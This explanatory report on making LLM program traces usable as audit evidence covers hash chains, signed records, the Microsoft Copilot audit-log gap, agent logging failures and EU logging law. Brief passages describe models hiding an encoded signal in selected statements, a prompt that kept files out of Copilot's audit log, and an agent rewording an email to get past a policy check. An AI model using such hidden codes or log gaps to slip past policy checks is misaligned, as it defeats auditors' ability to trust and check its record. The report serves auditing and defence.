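The developer can't see inside any call, which limits what they can infer from the program's structure. The structure can't explain call 31's score, but it does show where the unexplained part is and what information was available there.

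Messages may also carry more than their plain meaning. A selection model can pick two statements from a list of 25 in 300 ways, more than enough to encode one of four answers. The inference model would have to decode the signal, which seems unlikely in Creswell and Shanahan's system because they trained each model separately and never rewarded the whole system for correct answers. Training the models together could encourage such a code.

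Ordinary summaries are a more likely problem. If one call summarised the paper and another answered from the summary, the summary could mention the sugar pill in passing. The answer call would still never have read paragraph 31, but we could no longer claim that no information from that paragraph reached the answer. This hardly matters in the placebo program, because call 42 received only the instructions, the question and text from the paper.

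A more serious practical problem is that stronger models can now read a whole paper in one call, and a developer may reasonably prefer that. The model Reppert and colleagues used could handle about 4,000 tokens, and when they put as much of each paper as would fit into one prompt, only 30% of the placebo descriptions were correct. With the whole paper in the prompt, the inference would still be valid, but a reader couldn't use the trace to rule out any paragraph. One compromise is to have the model quote its evidence, then have a separate call judge the answer from the quotation alone.

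The model might still recognise the trial in that second call. Reppert and colleagues argue that if a call solves a task from written reasoning, with no other information that would let it solve the task directly, the reasoning must have been part of the causal chain. It is hard to rule out other information when the model may have read the trial report in training. We can therefore still infer that a call didn't read a paragraph it never received, but not that its answer must have come from the supplied text.

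Even that claim depends on a complete record. If call 42 had used a search tool that the tracer didn't record, the search might have returned paragraph 31, and the trace would look the same.

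## Traces as evidence for auditors

A developer who suspects that the trace of the placebo run is incomplete can inspect the tracer's code or run the program again. An outside auditor usually has to rely on a trace that the company under review recorded, stored and handed over.

Suppose a hospital acts on the answer "none" and later complains that the program misled it. The company replies that its verifier flagged the answer as doubtful and that the reviewer ignored the warning. The record of call 43 could settle the dispute, but the company's engineers can edit it, and the company would benefit if somebody changed "approved" to "could not judge". Even an honest company can't prove that it left the record alone.

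### Five properties of a usable log

| Property | Question about the placebo run | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the trace include every call and everything each call received? | The tracer missed a web search |
| Integrity | Is each record the same as when the tracer wrote it? | Somebody changed the verifier's verdict |
| Authenticity | Did the program's own tracer write it? | Somebody invented the run afterwards |
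| Retention | Does the trace still exist? | The company deleted it after 30 days |
| Access | Can the auditor read what the question requires? | The auditor gets timings but no text |

A log can be genuine, unchanged or complete without having the other two properties. For example, every record in a trace may be genuine and unchanged even though the record of one call is missing.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the verdict an auditor wants to reach, which has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the record is. The policy part can be "comply", "violate" or undecidable. Suppose the company's policy requires a person to approve every "none" before a reviewer receives it. If the trace has no field for approvals, an auditor can't decide whether the company followed the policy,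 however many other events it includes.

### A hash chain on three records

A hash chain connects the records of a log so that a change to one of them affects every later hash. Each hash covers the current record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, r_i is the i-th record, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" for h_0. Here is a chain for the last three events of the placebo run, with invented and shortened hashes.

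| i | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call 42 returned "none" | H(GENESIS, r₁) = 5b20 |
| 2 | Call 43 approved the answer | H(5b20, r₂) = e94d |
| 3 | The program sent "none" to the reviewer | H(e94d, r₃) = 17fa |

If somebody changes record 2 to "Call 43 could not judge the answer", the auditor recomputes the second hash from 5b20 and the new text and gets 88c3, which doesn't match the stored e94d. If the editor also replaces e94d with 88c3, the third hash no longer matches, because the tracer computed 17fa from e94d.

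A careful editor would recompute the third hash as well. H is public and needs no secret key, so anyone who can write to the log can rebuild the chain from the edited record onwards, and the result will look consistent. The auditor can therefore detect a full rewrite only by comparing the chain with a hash saved before the edit, somewhere the editor can't reach. If the hospital received 17fa on the day of the run, the auditor will notice that the rewritten chain ends in a different value.

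Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If somebody deletes record 3, the first two records and their hashes remain valid, and the company could deny that it ever sent the answer. Replaying the chain reveals a record missing from the middle but not records missing from the end, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it confirms nobody has altered or truncated the log. The remedy is again to keep the last hash elsewhere. Their paper suggests anchoring logs to an outside timestamping service as an optional extra.

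The outside party needs only the hash, so it doesn't have to read the company's text. But each hash protects only the records made before it was sent. If the company sends its latest hash every hour, it has up to an hour to rewrite the newest records unnoticed.

Even a well-anchored chain can't reveal an event that the tracer never logged. If call 42 used a search tool that the tracer didn't monitor, the three records would still form a valid chain. The chain also can't reveal that a record was false when it was written. A faulty tracer might write "could not judge" when the verifier had approved the answer, and the chain would preserve the mistake.

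To find such gaps, an auditor needs a record from another source. For example, the model provider bills the company for its calls, so the auditor can compare the provider's count of calls and tokens with the company's log. This wouldn't help with the sorting code, which runs only on the company's own machines.

### Logged, tamper-evident and attested

It helps to distinguish three levels of assurance.

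- **Logged** means that the runtime wrote a record, which anyone with write access can later change without leaving a sign.
- **Tamper-evident** means that an auditor can detect later changes to existing entries, as with a hash chain whose last hash is in outside hands.
- **Attested** means that a party or device outside the company's control has signed a statement about how the record came about.

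A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Nian and colleagues use a slightly different scale with four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They describe signed records as verifiable without relying on the original system, but that depends on who holds the key. A company that holds it can rewrite the log and sign it again. Once the hospital has a copy of the signed log, however, the company can't deny having issued that version.

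Attestation for the placebo program could take two forms. The model provider could sign each request with its response, so that the company couldn't alter the output of call 42 unnoticed. Or a protected chip in the company's server could sign a statement of which version of the tracer was running. An auditor who had read that version's code would know what it records, but wouldn't know whether another program had called the model without going through the tracer.

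Few systems seem to offer even the middle level. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they compared, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces in their survey.

Delay isn't a good reason to go without signed records. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, which checks an agent's tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, an agent making 200 tool calls would lose less than two seconds. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, some of the same researchers built the tool, and the attacks were a curated set.

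### The Copilot audit-log gap

A problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows that a log can be incomplete even if nobody tampers with it. Companies use Microsoft's audit log to check who opened which files, for instance after an employee leaves to join a competitor. If a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should include an entry naming that file.

On July 4, 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman noticed that the file Copilot had summarized was sometimes missing from the audit log entry. According to his account in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its summary. The request worked on any file, including ones he hadn't opened through Copilot before. Korman found the problem by accident while testing one of his company's products, so ordinary users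 may have triggered it without knowing.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. On August 2 the company told him that a full fix would be out on August 17 and that he could publish the next day. It rated the problem "important", one level below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers didn't have to install anything. On August 14 Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. Korman is the source for these replies, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have published its own account.

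Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) independently supports the fix. It describes a test in which the writer asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit record included the files Copilot had read. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had drawn attention to the gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix.

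A hash chain would have made no difference here, because the entries were incomplete when the system wrote them. The entry for a Copilot request came from a record of the interaction, and Korman notes that Copilot doesn't produce the ordinary "file accessed" event when it reads a file. The effect of his request suggests that the list of files depended partly on which links appeared in the answer, though Microsoft hasn't confirmed the cause. Logging at the point of access might have helped, because if the file store wrote an entry whenever it released a file, the wording of the answer couldn't affect the log.

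The log doesn't make Copilot's access look as though the user had opened the file directly, and Korman thinks this is right. A file store could avoid that confusion by recording both the assistant and the person it was working for. Its log would still miss accesses where the assistant answered from a search index that already contained the file's text, so the index would need its own log.

In the placebo program, the code that supplies paragraphs to each call should likewise record which ones it released, rather than rely on the model's citations, which may be incomplete or wrong.

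A logging failure can return after it has been fixed. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log some administrative actions from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025. These included changes to an agent's sharing, authentication and logging settings. Microsoft fixed this by October 5, but logging for two of the four event types later became unreliable again and was still unreliable in March 2026. An auditor can look for such failures by performing a few known actions and checking that each one appears in the log.

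### Who approved the prompt?

A trace of one run can show that call 42 used version 7 of the answer prompt, but usually not who approved version 7 or what tests it had passed. Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail logs such decisions over the life of a system. It includes technical events, such as training, evaluation, deployment and prompt changes, alongside approvals, waivers of normal controls, and people's statements about matters such as licensing. They call these statements "attestations", a different sense from the one above. The trail records each decision's owner, reason and scope.

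One example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version the customer used, which prompts and settings were active, and who had authorised them. In many companies this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and several tracking tools. With an audit trail, the investigators could filter one log by deployment identifier and read the events in order. They would still have to work out why the customer got bad advice, because the trail records the order of events but not their causes.

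Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library that writes these events to a hash-chained file. For requests to a running model, it stores hashes of the request and response, the delay and, optionally, a short preview of the text. This protects privacy but wouldn't provide enough information to explain the placebo error. The two kinds of record work best together, with the version numbers in the trace pointing to the approvals in the audit trail. The paper shows that the library can be built but doesn't test whether auditors reach better conclusions with it.

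Nian and colleagues focus on what the agent does while it runs. In one of their examples, an agent sends an email containing customer data. A policy check had blocked an earlier version, the agent had reworded it, and a person had then approved it, but the log shows only the sent email. Without a record of the earlier events, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy.

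The proposed "Auditability Card" is a short form on which developers state which actions and phases their system records, which policies an auditor can check, how far back responsibility can be traced, what protects the log, and what happens if logs are missing. The card would take little effort to adopt and would let customers compare products. According to the responsibility entry in the sample card for Aegis, the tool records who made the call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

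The evidence that the proposal is needed is weaker. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, but a security problem is only an indirect sign that a system would be hard to audit. Nian and colleagues also tested whether an auditor who had lost the logs could use statistical signals hidden in the agents' word choices to work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In the ordinary tests, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. With all identifiers removed, a measure of attribution by agent fell to between 22% and 24%. With four to six agents in the tests, random guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the method recovered very little in that condition unless the measure is stricter than a simple count of correct attributions.

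They acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they haven't carried out a complete audit of any deployed system.

### A2E, an auditing engine for agents

"Auditing" can also mean a thorough assessment of quality. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents A2E, which can test nine agent harnesses on 23 benchmarks. A harness is the software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and decides when to stop. A2E records each run as OpenTelemetry-compatible spans in a central database, and evaluators score the run's planning, tool use, answer, cost and safety.

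In one pair of runs, two harnesses used the same model to update a piece of scientific software, and both scored zero for correctness. The traces showed that one had inspected the files with six commands and then stopped. The other had repaired and installed the software and confirmed that its example worked, but ran out of time before the required tests.

The results also give auditors a reason to examine the whole program, not just its model. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a customer-service benchmark ranged from 35% with one harness to 85% with another.

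A2E's database lets an evaluator apply a new measure to old runs without repeating them, which would help an auditor whose questions arise after the runs. But the paper describes no hash chain, signatures or other tamper evidence, so A2E gives the auditor no assurance that a trace is genuine. The read-only viewing interface prevents accidental changes, but it does not stop someone with direct access to the database from altering a trace.

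### How long the law requires logs to exist

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act's logging duties fall on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it in their work.

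| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log relevant events | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the Act's three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping providers monitor their systems after sale, and monitoring the systems in operation. This general rule doesn't require a record of every step. Depending on what the system is for, a provider might satisfy it with far fewer than the 48 spans of the placebo run.

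Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on personal data, can change it. BAUER GROUP's compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*, gives the same minimum for deployers. Default settings may fall slightly short. Under its pay-as-you-go plan, Microsoft keeps audit logs for non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days, but six calendar months last 181 to 184 days.

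None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

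Two of those standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common requirements and an information model for event logs in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, when Smith (2026) stressed in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was finished. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists its publication date as May 30, 2027. If it is published on time, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to adapt.

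In the US, recent state laws focus on developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027, with 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect the same day adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These duties cover safety practices and serious incidents. They don't require developers to keep step-level traces, though traces would help a developer that has only 72 hours to report an incident.

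### Personal data and trade secrets

If the placebo program read patients' notes instead of published papers, any auditor with full access to its traces could read those notes too. Ojewale and colleagues recommend favoring metadata over raw text, redacting any raw text that is kept, and recording who views the logs. They also warn that audit logs shouldn't become a way to monitor workers.

Auditors could not complete many audits with metadata alone, though. If the company stores the text of each run separately, it can let the auditor open only the relevant runs, such as the one that produced an answer someone complained about.

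To estimate how often the program makes serious errors, the auditor can take a random sample of runs. The auditor chooses the sample after the company hands over the last hash of its log, which commits it to a fixed set of runs. A company that knew the sample in advance could clean up those runs before handing over the hash. If 5% of runs contain a serious error that the auditor would recognise, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

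The chain depends on every record staying the same, but a company can still delete personal data if the tracer stores the texts elsewhere. For each text, the tracer puts only a hash of the text combined with a random number in the chain, and stores the number outside the chain too. If a patient asks the hospital to delete a note, the company deletes both the text and the number, and the chain still verifies. An auditor can then confirm that a text once existed but can no longer find out what it was. Nian and colleagues leave open how much a company can delete or hide before an audit stops being useful.

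Fuller logs also create legal risks for the companies that keep them. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that the other side in a lawsuit could demand a file if records show Copilot opened it, even briefly. This gives companies a reason to log less, so voluntary logging probably won't be enough where the people affected have no other way to find out what happened.

Trade secrets are often easier to protect than personal data, because an auditor can promise confidentiality and publish only the conclusions. Companies that won't share their logs with one another can use Ojewale and colleagues' signed pointers. For example, a model supplier could publish a signed pointer to a test report, with the report's hash and the model version. A customer's auditor could then check that the supplier hasn't swapped the report, although the pointer doesn't show whether the tests were any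 good.

How much the company must reveal also depends on the question. The auditor needs the record of call 43 to settle whether the verifier approved "none", but not the scoring prompt, which the company may regard as its most valuable secret. The auditor would probably also need the prompt to judge whether the company took reasonable care in choosing paragraphs. If the company refuses, the auditor should report that question as undecidable and name the missing field.
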